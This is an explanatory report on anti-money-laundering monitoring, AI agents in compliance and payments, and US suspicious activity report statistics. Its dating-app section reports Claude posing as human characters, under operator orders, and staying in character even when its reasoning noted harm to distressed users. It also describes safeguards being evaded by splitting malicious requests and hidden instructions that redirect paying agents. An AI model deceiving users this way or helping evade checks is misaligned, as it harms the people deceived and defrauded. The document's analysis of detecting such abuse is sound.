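A machine-learning model can weigh many details of a customer's behaviour at once instead of applying a fixed threshold to a few of them. Banks have used such models to rank alerts and detect changes in a customer's habits. But Östman, Callisen and colleagues write in *AMLGENTEX* (2025) that most monitoring systems still rely on rules. Many of the researchers work for the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, so they have some direct knowledge of these systems.

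A model normally learns from past cases of money laundering, but banks have few confirmed ones. If it is trained on suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead, it learns what investigators found suspicious, including their mistakes. At TD Bank, such a model might have learned that payments between jewellers were safe. Launderers also change their methods once they realise a bank has noticed them.

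To get around the lack of confirmed cases, Östman and colleagues built a simulator that generates artificial payments, including some by artificial launderers. Because the researchers know who the launderers are, they can count how many a detection system misses, which a real bank can't do. But they also decide how the launderers behave, so a system that does well in the simulation may still miss a real criminal who behaves differently.

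More recent work uses AI agents, which can search records and choose what to look at next. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype, set in a Danish financial start-up, that reviews alerts and drafts reports. The researchers tried it on 816,227 trades in digital collectibles from games. Their rules produced 3,055,724 alerts, partly because one trade could trigger several, for both the buyer and the seller. The agents wrote organised case files explaining why a trade looked suspicious. These files could save a reviewer a good deal of time, but because the alerts came from rules, a well-written file did not establish that the trader was a criminal.

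*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the records of 24 real cryptocurrency thefts and other security incidents between 2018 and 2025, about 5 million transfers in total. In each case, the agent received a few transfers known to be part of the incident and searched the surrounding records to follow the money through other accounts and currencies. It then submitted a list of the transfers it considered relevant, and the researchers compared this list with the findings of earlier studies of the same incident.

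With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent had an average precision of about 81 per cent. Its searches found about 85 per cent of the relevant transfers, whether or not it then put them on its list. For the very large theft from the exchange Bybit, models with similar precision differed substantially in how many of the relevant transfers they kept.

The agents' precision of 81 per cent is a strong result for work that investigators have mostly done by hand, but it is not directly comparable with the 4 per cent for bank alerts. The agents started with a known crime and a lead to follow, so the base rate was much higher than in a bank's ordinary monitoring. The 81 per cent is also an average that gives each case the same weight, although the cases differed widely. In one, 90 per cent of the transfers in the records were relevant, so even a careless agent would have had high precision, while in another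 only 0.7 per cent were. The agents could also see every transfer on a public blockchain, whereas a bank cannot follow money after it moves to another bank.

Agents are therefore likely to help more with investigating alerts than with deciding whom to flag. If they make reviews much cheaper, a bank will have less reason to switch off its rules as TD Bank did. It may also file more reports, since regulators punish banks far more readily for missing suspicious activity than for reporting too much. One expert quoted by Thomson Reuters in April 2026 expects AI agents to "guarantee that there will be more SARs filed", and not necessarily better ones.

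## A network of fake dating apps run on Claude

An AI provider that monitors its customers has mostly text to go on, and in one large fraud the text looked harmless.

During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters who chatted with at least 25,000 people on dating apps that claimed to have only human users. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from Claude in that period. It traced the characters to an app studio in China, which had used Claude to build more than 20 of these apps for American users. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-15001.

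This was fraud, and Anthropic does not describe any laundering of the proceeds. But the case is the best documented test so far of whether an AI provider can detect financial crime, because Anthropic explains what the studio told the model to do, how it divided the work and what the conversations looked like. The test is incomplete because nobody knows how many similar networks Anthropic has missed.

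### How the apps made money

About three in four of the profiles users swiped through belonged to Claude's characters. Users had a limited allowance for matching and messaging, and had to buy in-app coins to get more. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that the characters were automated, to put off anyone who asked for a photo or video call, and to take each relationship through a fixed series of stages. The apps also showed users invented likes and visitors, and kept a record of who seemed to doubt that their matches were human.

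The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Their main job was to convince doubtful users that the app was genuine. Even these workers didn't have to write their own replies, because a small model from another company suggested three and the worker tapped one. That model also rated the attractiveness of faces, and a third model edited the profile pictures. The other providers would have seen even less of the fraud than Anthropic did.

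The studio took similar care to deceive Apple and Google. Its apps had an interface that appeared only during app store review, and it varied the names in their code so the stores would not notice the apps were related. It could also hide the page that sent payments to outside processors. Anthropic banned the accounts, gave Apple and Google the details and alerted the other AI companies. It does not say how much users spent or how it first noticed the studio.

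### Nothing wrong in any one conversation

Anthropic found that the deception and the charges were "not visible from inside any exchange". The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, which may also charge for messages and tell the model to stay in character. Unlike the studio's users, the users of an ordinary app know they are talking to a program, because the app has told them. The text Claude received did not include what users had been told.

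AI providers check much of their traffic with classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a piece of text breaks the rules. A classifier that read one message at a time could have caught the fake dating apps only by flagging flirting. It would then also have flagged messages from novelists, users of honest companion apps and people who wanted help replying to a real date.

The network did leave some clues, however. A provider could reasonably look for instructions never to admit to being automated, even though some games and companion apps use them too. It could require every app with such an instruction to let the model tell the truth when a user seriously asks whether it is automated. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified harm to the user in its written reasoning, including when someone disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but its replies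 stayed in character. A system that checked the reasoning could have sent these conversations to a reviewer, who might then have asked what kind of app this was.

On average, each character sent about 36 messages a day and had about five people to talk to, which an enthusiastic human might manage, so counting messages per character would not have helped reveal the network. Only the total was strange, at about two messages a second, day and night.

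Criminals can also create this problem deliberately by dividing up their work. Anthropic describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards were less reliable when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking programming tasks across several sessions. A money launderer could likewise ask for a contract in one conversation and the matching invoice in another.

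### What the accounts have in common

A provider can find some of these schemes by comparing accounts. In GTG-15001, the studio sent its traffic through a proxy server in the United States, so requests that appeared to come from separate customers shared a network address. Its characters also had similar instructions. Payment methods can be another clue. The Chinese company with the pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts relied on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

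Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool for finding such patterns without staff reading everyone's conversations. Claude notes the topic and other features of each conversation, groups similar conversations and summarises each group without private details. Analysts see the summaries, and authorised safety staff can examine individual accounts if a group looks suspicious. In September 2024 the tool revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts.

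Clio also found conversations that the ordinary classifiers had missed because the user was asking for a translation. This matters for fraud, since translation is one of the main things scam centres want from a model. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted CV advice and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat. Clio can make mistakes too, and at the time Anthropic did not let it trigger bans automatically. It left out some customers whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

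Anthropic learned from an independent researcher, rather than through software, about the Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. The bot was an earlier, smaller operation similar to the dating apps.

Banks can also link accounts, by looking for customers who share an address, phone number or beneficial owner and by following transfers between accounts. These links are usually stronger than an AI provider's, because the bank has checked its customers' names and the transfers show who sent money to whom. An AI provider can instead compare what its customers write. Two strangers are unlikely to write the same page of instructions independently, though both may have copied it from the internet.

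Other links can be just as innocent. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and people who use the same virtual private network may be otherwise unrelated. Resellers make links even harder to interpret because they mix the traffic of unrelated customers. The dating studio got its access through resellers in China, so a shared address or payment card might have led Anthropic to a reseller without revealing the fraud.

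Anthropic says its general measures against abusive accounts often shut down accounts of this kind. That stops the messages for a while. But a provider that bans an account only for resale may never learn that the account was used to defraud people, and then nobody warns the victims or the app stores.

A business check could have helped if the studio had bought its access openly. Anthropic could have asked which apps the studio ran, downloaded one and read the promise that everyone on it was human. Comparing that promise with the studio's instructions to Claude would have exposed the deception more easily than reading even a large number of chats.

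### Which laundering patterns show up in text

Some typologies that banks use have rough equivalents in an AI service. The table lists signs a provider might look for, and the honest customers who would also show them.

| Laundering typology | What an AI provider might see | Honest people who do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting cash deposits | Questions about reporting thresholds | Compliance staff, shopkeepers, students |
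| Using shell companies | Formation papers for several companies | Lawyers, accountants, formation agents |
| Issuing false invoices | Invoices with altered prices or quantities | Bookkeepers correcting errors |
| Recruiting money mules | Job advertisements for people to receive and forward payments | Mainly fraud trainers and researchers |
| Controlling many accounts | Accounts with the same instructions, address or payment card | App developers, universities, customers of a reseller |
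| Acting out of keeping with the stated business | A "translation agency" running thousands of romantic characters | Businesses that have changed their plans |
| Moving money quickly through an account | Nothing, unless the model handles payments | Not applicable |

The patterns in the first three rows are close to useless on their own. An accountant may draft fifty invoices in a day, and a false invoice can look exactly like a real one. The provider can't check whether anyone shipped the goods, so it can't tell that an invoice is false unless the user reveals it, for example by asking for an invoice to cover a payment that had no business purpose.

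A sequence of requests can reveal more than a single request. Someone might ask about the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, then for a schedule of deposits just below it, then for a story to tell the bank. But a compliance officer preparing a training exercise could make the same requests in the same order, so a reviewer would need to know who the customer was. A careful launderer would also make each request from a different account with the AI provider, so that no single account showed the whole sequence.

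Recruiting mules is a better target, because few honest jobs consist of receiving money in a personal account and passing it on. Activity that doesn't fit the customer's business is also a good target, but the provider can recognize it only if it has asked what the business does.

Anthropic has tried something similar for hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched activity from 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams share. They recorded 13,873 instances of 482 techniques and gave each account a risk score out of 100 that reflected the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the possible harm.

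The most common techniques, such as disguising malicious code, turned up about equally among high-risk and low-risk users. The number of techniques was also a weak indicator of how dangerous a user was. The strongest sign of danger was using the model to move from one hacked computer to others on the same network, which only 54 of the accounts had done. The most common requests on a list for financial crime might also be the least informative.

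The study included only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so it can't show how many honest people, such as security professionals, would match these patterns. Guru and colleagues also found that the catalogue had no entry for the behavior that distinguished their most dangerous user, who had an AI agent carry out a long attack largely by itself. A list of laundering typologies for AI services would have to change as criminals found new uses for the models, and someone would have to test it on ordinary customers before using it to accuse anyone.

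### One offender in 100,000

In a hypothetical example, an AI provider has one billion users, and 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000, use it for financial crime. A detection system flags 90 per cent of the offenders and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

The system flags 9,000 offenders and about one million innocent people, so only about 0.9 per cent of the flagged users are offenders. For half of the flagged users to be offenders, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0009 per cent, or one innocent user in 111,000.

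Even the original 0.1 per cent is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it refers to users rather than messages. Suppose a classifier checks messages one at a time and is wrong about one innocent message in 1,000. Someone who sends 1,000 innocent messages a year would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. A provider therefore can't treat a classifier's error rate per message as the share of users it will wrongly flag.

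The result changes greatly if the provider narrows the group first. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows the same system checking groups that the provider has selected in different ways.

| Users checked | Offenders in the group | Offenders flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision | Share of all offenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one billion | 10,000 | 9,000 | 999,990 | 0.9% | 90% |
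| 10 million with some suspicious links | 8,000 | 7,200 | 9,992 | 42% | 72% |
| 1 million with strong suspicious links | 5,000 | 4,500 | 995 | 82% | 45% |
| 1 million chosen at random | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.09% |

The random group shows that checking fewer people does not by itself improve precision. The people selected must include a higher share of offenders than the whole population does, and choosing accounts that share instructions or payment cards might achieve this. But the group with the strongest links leaves out half of the offenders before the classifier runs. A lone swindler with one account would probably be among them.

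The table is also somewhat optimistic because it assumes the same error rate in every group. Innocent people with suspicious links may resemble offenders in other ways too. A million users of resellers and companion apps will include many who hide their location and flirt for hours. If the false-positive rate in that group were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, precision would fall from 82 to 31 per cent.

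A large provider could probably afford to review a million flags a year. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 80 people, a small team compared with a large bank's compliance department. The bigger problem would be that a stranger had read a million people's private conversations for no good reason. Those people would be harmed much more if the provider closed their accounts or reported them to the state without a proper review.

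Linking accounts also reduces the amount of reading. An investigator who knows that 4,700 characters belong to one studio can treat them as a single case and decide about all of them after reading a sample of the chats.

### Agents that can pay

The comparison with banks becomes closer when a model can spend money. A user may tell an AI agent to buy a certain pair of shoes if the price falls below £80, and the agent then searches the shops and pays. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists several products launched for such purchases in spring 2026. In March, Visa began its Agentic Ready programme, whose first phase included Britain and the rest of Europe, and the payments company Stripe introduced a protocol for payments between machines. World and Coinbase launched a way to show that a human is behind an agent. In April, American Express launched a product that includes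 protection for agents' purchases.

British regulators expect this to go further. The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) expects AI systems to start transactions and carry out decisions within limits the customer has agreed to. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was probably unrealistic to have a person approve everything an AI agent does, and that regulators might need better ways of deciding who is accountable.

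An agent gives the provider some of the information that chat lacks. Suppose the trafficker with the restaurant lets an agent use the business account. He tells it to pay a new supplier $20,000 twice a week, and later asks it to write invoices for the payments already made. The provider sees the payments, as the bank does, but it also sees the instructions and that the invoices were written afterwards. Some honest owners are late with their paperwork, but this pattern is a much better reason for a review than a request for an invoice alone.

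The provider could then borrow some of the banks' rules. It could compare payments with the customer's stated business, and look for money that leaves as soon as it arrives or many customers paying the same unfamiliar account. But it would see only what its own agent did, so it would miss any payments the owner made through his bank's app and any work he gave to another company's agent.

Banks would also need to adjust their rules, because legitimate agents don't shop like people. An agent might make a dozen small purchases from different shops within a minute, which could look like a thief testing stolen card numbers. Until providers and banks know how agents normally behave, the old thresholds are likely to produce many false alerts.

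Agents may be most useful for detecting fraud against their own users. A criminal can hide instructions in a product listing that trick an agent into paying the wrong person. The bank sees a payment from a customer who has authorised the agent, but the provider may have a record of the page with the hidden instructions. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, predicts that Britain will have to extend its rules on refunding fraud victims to such cases. It suggests that the developer might be responsible if the weakness was in the agent's software. A provider that had to pay for these losses would have a stronger reason to look for this fraud than TD Bank had to look for launderers.

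It is unclear who would pay. A user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not approved each purchase, so the usual distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments is hard to apply. Pinsent Masons suggests checking separately what the user allowed and whether each payment stayed within those limits. It also thinks regulators may create a new category of regulated firm for this kind of payment.

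The FCA is considering changes but has not settled on any. In March 2026 it said it would examine whether payments made by AI agents need new rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). In July, the Mills Review recommended that the FCA look within three to six months at general-purpose language models that operate outside its rules. That work would include how people use these models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. It mainly concerns consumer protection, and a provider could come under financial regulation for that reason without taking on a bank's duty to look for money laundering.

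The companies that move the money already have that duty in most cases, and they see payments from every source, so it would make little sense for an AI provider to repeat all their checks. The provider could help most by recording what the user told the agent to do and giving that record to the bank or the authorities when a payment looks suspicious and the law allows it.

Spending limits would protect consumers but do little to stop a determined launderer. Pinsent Masons describes a digital token that would let an agent spend only for certain purposes and for a limited time. A launderer could set up a thousand agents with £100 each, just as some launderers split cash into small deposits. Each agent would stay within its limit, so the provider would have to notice that one person controlled them all.

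## US suspicious activity reports: volume, use and results

When monitoring gives an American bank reason to suspect a customer, the bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN without telling the customer. Banks and other firms now file more than four million of these reports a year. A government that wanted AI providers to report suspicious users might well copy much of this system, although it is hard to find out what the reports achieve.

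### From the restaurant to the database

Suppose a reviewer at the trafficker's bank asks why the restaurant deposits $60,000 a week instead of $15,000. The owner says business is good, but his card takings haven't risen. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), the bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money came from illegal activity, among other grounds. It doesn't need proof of a crime, and "reason to suspect" covers a bank that chose not to think about the deposits.

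The bank usually has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. In the report, it lists the account owner's details and the amounts and dates, and explains in its own words what seemed wrong.

The bank can't warn the owner, who might otherwise move the money or destroy his records. The owner generally can't sue the bank for reporting him, even if he is innocent. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, write that the USA PATRIOT Act strengthened both rules, reducing transparency and privacy. Under these rules, a bank takes almost no risk by filing a weak report, and an innocent customer never learns of the report and so can't correct it.

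A review team may read a suspicious activity report soon after it reaches FinCEN's database. The IRS (2026) says its criminal investigators lead or join such teams in 94 federal court districts, and the teams pass leads to the right agency. Otherwise, the report may go unread for years until, for example, a detective on a drug case searches for a name that appears in it. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies could use its search tool and ran about 2.5 million searches that year. Federal agencies with the data in their own systems ran another 61 million. FinCEN does not say how many of these searches found anything useful.

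If a user opened an account under an invented name, a search for the user's real name would rarely find the AI provider's report on it, unless the report also contained an identifier such as a phone number or bank account number.

### How many reports

In *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars uses FinCEN data to count 4.105 million SARs in 2025, a record and 8 per cent more than in 2024. It attributes about 2.19 million of them to banks, savings associations and credit unions. FinCEN's own review gives a higher total, 4.8 million, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The different dates can't explain the gap, because filings were rising and the lower figure covers the later period. A similar gap exists for 2022, so the two series probably count reports differently.

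The number of reports grew in both series. Judge and Kashyap put it at just over 60,000 in 1996, 280,000 in 2002 and 1.7 million in 2014. Some of the increase came from requiring more kinds of firm to file, but banks also file far more than they used to. Judge and Kashyap say the available data can't show whether banks are filing poor reports to protect themselves, seeing more fraud or getting better at detecting it.

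### Many cases use the reports, but few start with one

The IRS publishes the most detailed figures on how investigators use SARs. According to its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), IRS criminal investigators searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases in fiscal 2025. In 79.7 per cent of the investigations they opened, the main suspect was the subject of at least one SAR. But only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a BSA report, a category that also includes the automatic reports on large cash transactions. SARs prompted 89.3 per cent of those investigations, or about 10.4 per cent of the total.

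Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Act, uses these figures to argue that the system doesn't work. His paper *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) wrongly gives 11.7 per cent as the share of investigations that SARs alone started. Using data from earlier years, he estimates that there were 2,631 investigations in total and concludes that reports of all kinds started about 275 of them. If his total is right, SARs started about 275 and reports of all kinds about 308. The correction hardly affects his argument, since firms filed 28.7 million reports that year.

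The high and low percentages are compatible. Suppose a former waiter tells the IRS that a restaurant owner keeps two sets of books. Investigators open a case, search the database and find a bank's SAR, which leads them to an account they didn't know about. The case counts towards the 79.7 per cent, but not towards the 11.7 per cent, because the waiter's tip, not the SAR, prompted it.

Neither percentage is a good measure of how useful the reports are. The higher one includes cases in which the SAR contained nothing new to investigators, or in which the bank filed it only after investigators asked for the owner's records. The lower one leaves out cases in which a SAR saved a failing investigation. The IRS also reports a 98 per cent conviction rate in cases that used the data, but it gives no rate for similar cases that didn't, and federal prosecutors win most of their cases anyway.

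Anthony's comparison of 28.7 million reports with 275 investigations exaggerates the waste. About three-quarters of the reports are automatic cash reports, and the IRS is only one of the hundreds of agencies that use the database. A single case can also draw on many reports. In 37 successful prosecutions nominated for a FinCEN award, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, about 437 per case. These were presumably some of the best cases, but they show why we shouldn't expect one investigation for every report.

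Suspicious activity reports also have uses outside individual investigations. According to Judge and Kashyap, FinCEN went through 7,000 reports in 2022 and found 454 about transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. It then told banks how these people were moving their assets.

Anthony has a stronger argument about privacy. If the reports help mainly after investigators have noticed a crime, he says, investigators could get a warrant for the bank records instead. They would need to know which banks to ask. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act partly solves this problem by letting FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they hold accounts for someone reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive answers. Investigators would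 learn from a positive answer where the restaurant owner banks, but not that a bank employee once found his deposits strange. The requests also wouldn't help with the tenth of IRS cases that began with a SAR.

### What investigators don't record

Better evidence would require agencies to record which reports helped them, and GAO found in 2022 that they largely don't. Congress had ordered the Department of Justice to publish yearly statistics on how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them. The department said the agencies' computer systems made it hard to connect a search of the reports with the outcome of a case. FinCEN therefore can't give banks comprehensive advice on which reports are useful.

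FinCEN surveys the people who search its database, and 91 per cent of about 1,400 respondents in fiscal 2025 found the information valuable. But people who value the database may be more likely to respond. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2 to 10 per cent of recipients responded to FinCEN's surveys between 2018 and 2022, and FinCEN now warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

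An earlier GAO survey, which Judge and Kashyap summarise, is more reliable because it used a representative sample from six large federal users of the database. It found that 72 per cent of respondents had used the reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. The reports are therefore part of ordinary detective work, but the survey does not show how many cases would have failed without them.

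In 2024 GAO recommended that the Department of Justice work with other agencies to produce government-wide figures on the results of money-laundering investigations. The office that was building a suitable database closed in 2025, and the recommendation is still open.

### Pol's estimate

AML rules are supposed to deprive criminals of their money as well as provide investigators with useful reports. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a Marginal Revolution blog post that argues for scrapping the rules, quotes the figures behind these estimates. Criminals make an estimated $3 trillion a year, the authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

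The $3 trillion is a rough guess, as all such totals are, but Pol's conclusion about the share would hold even if the total were far off. If criminals made only $1 trillion, the authorities would still be intercepting only 0.3 per cent of it. Judge and Kashyap cite a 2011 United Nations estimate of 0.2 per cent and a 2016 Europol estimate of 1.1 per cent, the highest they found.

The cost is less certain. A survey by LexisNexis, a company that sells compliance products, estimated worldwide spending on financial-crime compliance at $214 billion in 2020 and $274 billion in 2022. Abolishing AML rules would save less than that, because banks use much of the same staff and software to enforce sanctions, and a careful lender would check its customers to some extent without any law. GAO examined a group of American institutions in 2020 and found that the direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy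 Act were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the smaller ones and less than 1 per cent at the larger ones.

There is a bigger problem with using seizures to measure success. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred nearly all laundering would leave little to seize, while a weak one could seize large sums if enough dirty money was moving. The main benefit a government hopes for is also less crime, rather than the money it seizes. Seizing a trafficker's $1 million transfers it to the state, but the public gains most if trafficking becomes less profitable and fewer people take it up.

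Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and that his findings "cannot be definitive". His estimate is good evidence that authorities recover very little criminal money, but much weaker evidence that the rules achieve nothing.

### The cost of avoiding banks

The Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that AML rules work like a tax on crime. Its example comes from a study of six Dutch police investigations between 2003 and 2011, in which officers seized the accounts of people who smuggled drug money to Colombia. A typical package held €300,000. The smugglers paid about 3 per cent to change small notes into €500 notes, another 2 to 3 per cent to the courier, and smaller amounts for flights and altered luggage. Including the brokers' profits and the occasional lost package, the service cost 10 to 15 per cent.

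A bank transfer would have cost about 0.5 per cent, so a trafficker who avoided the banks paid perhaps €30,000 to €45,000 per package instead of €1,500. By Pol's measure, this would be a complete failure if the police never found any of the money.

If the rules added 10 percentage points to the cost of laundering a tenth of Pol's $3 trillion in criminal funds, criminals would lose $30 billion a year. That is ten times what the authorities intercept, but a tenth of what Pol estimates businesses spend on compliance.

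Nobody knows whether those invented numbers are realistic. The six Dutch cases may not be typical, and the study describes its explanation of why traffickers used such an expensive method as highly speculative. One reader of the post objected that the fees went to other criminals, so criminals as a whole lost less than the traffickers did.

Criminals may also move their laundering to places with weaker rules. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a recent paper, co-authored by its economist Alessandro Peri, on how international rules against laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold elsewhere. A country that measured only its own laundering would then overestimate how much its rules had reduced laundering overall.

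### Why nobody can add up the benefits

A full comparison would include deterrence, but Ferwerda (2018) shows in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* how little of it anyone can measure. He collected figures from 27 European Union countries and used them to estimate yearly costs and benefits for a hypothetical country of 10 million people, because no real country had figures for every item.

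| Item | Best estimate per year | Range or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: duties of banks and other firms | €22.1 million | One Dutch estimate |
| Cost: supervising those firms | €14.3 million | €0.3 million to €112.2 million |
| Cost: financial intelligence unit | €2.9 million | €0.7 million to €9.9 million |
| Cost: punishing launderers | €2.1 million | One Irish estimate |
| Cost: police, prosecutors and courts | €1.8 million | Mainly Hungarian figures |
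| Cost: policy staff | €0.9 million | €0.1 million to €1.8 million |
| Cost: lost privacy, delayed payments | Not estimated | |
| Benefit: confiscated money | €0.5 million | €0.01 million to €1.0 million |
| Benefit: fines, less laundering, less crime, a healthier economy, safer banks | Unknown | |

The known costs are about €44 million, roughly 93 times the only quantified benefit. That ratio is close to Pol's, but Ferwerda's costs are about €4.40 per person, while Pol's are about $38 per person in the world. Differences in prices and dates explain some of this gap, but one of the estimates is probably far off.

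Ferwerda's small figure for confiscated money is partly a guess. Most of the launderers in his data had committed the original crime themselves, so courts might have confiscated their money even without a laundering law, and he reduced the figure to allow for this.

The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of the benefits either. Ferwerda notes that if a country's banks file more reports, laundering may have increased, or better detection may be driving launderers away. Officials also disagreed about the goal. Some told him it was to reduce crime, others that it was to confiscate assets or comply with FATF.

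Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that American AML rules deter some crime, mainly because investigators use the data so much. That inference is reasonable, but investigators' use of the data doesn't measure deterrence. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that the rules make laundering more expensive and investigations easier, but it doesn't show whether these benefits are worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

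### Crying wolf

Filing more reports can even make the system work worse. Takáts (2006) presents an economic model of how this happens in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, whose title refers to the fable of a boy whose false alarms taught everyone to ignore him. In the model, a bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the authorities, who use the reports to decide whom to investigate. The bank may be fined if it fails to report a case of laundering.

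A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each report costs the bank $100, and the authorities discover one in ten of the cases it fails to report. If a transaction has a probability *p* of being laundering, the bank expects to lose *p* × 0.1 × the fine by staying silent. It will therefore file a report whenever

*p* > $100 / (0.1 × fine)

Suppose a bank has 100 transactions that each have a 50 per cent chance of being laundering, 10,000 with a 1 per cent chance and one million with a 0.01 per cent chance.

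| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if the chance exceeds | Reports filed | Real cases among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 10,100 | 150 | 1.5% |
| $100 million | 0.001% | 1,010,100 | 250 | 0.02% |

Banks report five times as many real cases under the highest fine as under the lowest. But if investigators have time for only 100 reports and can't tell good ones from bad, they will find 50 cases under the lowest fine, one or two under the middle fine and probably none under the highest. A bank that reported every transaction would give the authorities no more information than a bank that reported nothing.

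The rise in American SARs fits the model, as does Anthony's finding that the share of IRS investigations that began with a SAR has fallen four years in a row. But more fraud could also explain the rise, and the share may have fallen because the IRS received more leads from other sources. TD Bank filed too few reports, the opposite of what the model predicts, presumably because its managers did not expect a large fine.

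Italian data allow a better test. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential records to compare changes in reporting at inspected and uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory would lead one to fear. Heavy fines may still have the effect that Takáts describes, because an inspector can show a bank what a good report looks like and a fine alone does not. The study did not measure the effect on crime.

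Weak reports are a bigger problem for review teams looking for new leads, because they have to find the good reports among the rest. A detective can search for the restaurant owner's name without reading a million other reports. This may be one reason why SARs help with many investigations but start few. Software that ranks the reports well would reduce the problem for investigators, but the database would still hold suspicions about a great many innocent people.

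If a legislature fined AI providers heavily for every fraudster they failed to report, and protected them from lawsuits by the users they did report, providers would have the same reasons as banks to over-report. Their reports would probably be less accurate than banks' reports, because offenders are likely to be a smaller share of AI users than of bank customers.

### American attempts to cut low-value reports

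American regulators have started to reduce the pressure to file SARs. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators published answers to common questions, clarifying that a bank does not have to report a customer merely because a cash deposit is close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid such a report. It also doesn't have to separately review every customer it has reported to see whether the activity continued, or write down why it decided not to file.

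The guidance did not change the law, but it allowed banks to drop habits they had adopted to satisfy examiners. The advice on cash deposits could matter a good deal because, according to Forvis Mazars, transactions below the cash-reporting limit made up 8.65 per cent of the activity that banks and credit unions reported in 2025, the third-largest category. The guidance came too late to have much effect on that year's record total.

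In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule to judge AML programmes by their effectiveness instead of by "mere technical compliance" (FinCEN, 2026). Under the rule, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain enforcement or supervisory actions only over the most serious failures in running it. K2 Integrity (2026), a consultancy, reports that the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued the final version.

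Three bank regulators made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposals in late October. It says the Federal Reserve would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. Banks would have to direct more of their effort to higher-risk customers.

In terms of Takáts's model, the proposal lowers the fine a bank expects for an occasional missed case, so the bank has less reason to file its weakest reports. But some banks may also put less effort into finding serious cases. Under the new rule, a bank like TD Bank might dismiss more of its regulators' early warnings as too minor to act on.

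*Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reports that money-laundering fines and tax-fraud investigations both fell sharply in 2025, as the Trump administration moved federal agents to immigration work. Smaller fines may discourage defensive reports, but even excellent reports achieve little without enough investigators to follow them up.

FinCEN has also reduced how much information companies and banks must collect. In August 2026 it finalized the exemption of American companies from the federal ownership register. It had already excused banks from checking a company's owners again for each new account, and in November it proposed writing that relief into its rules, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The proposal would also specify what a bank must find out about each owner.

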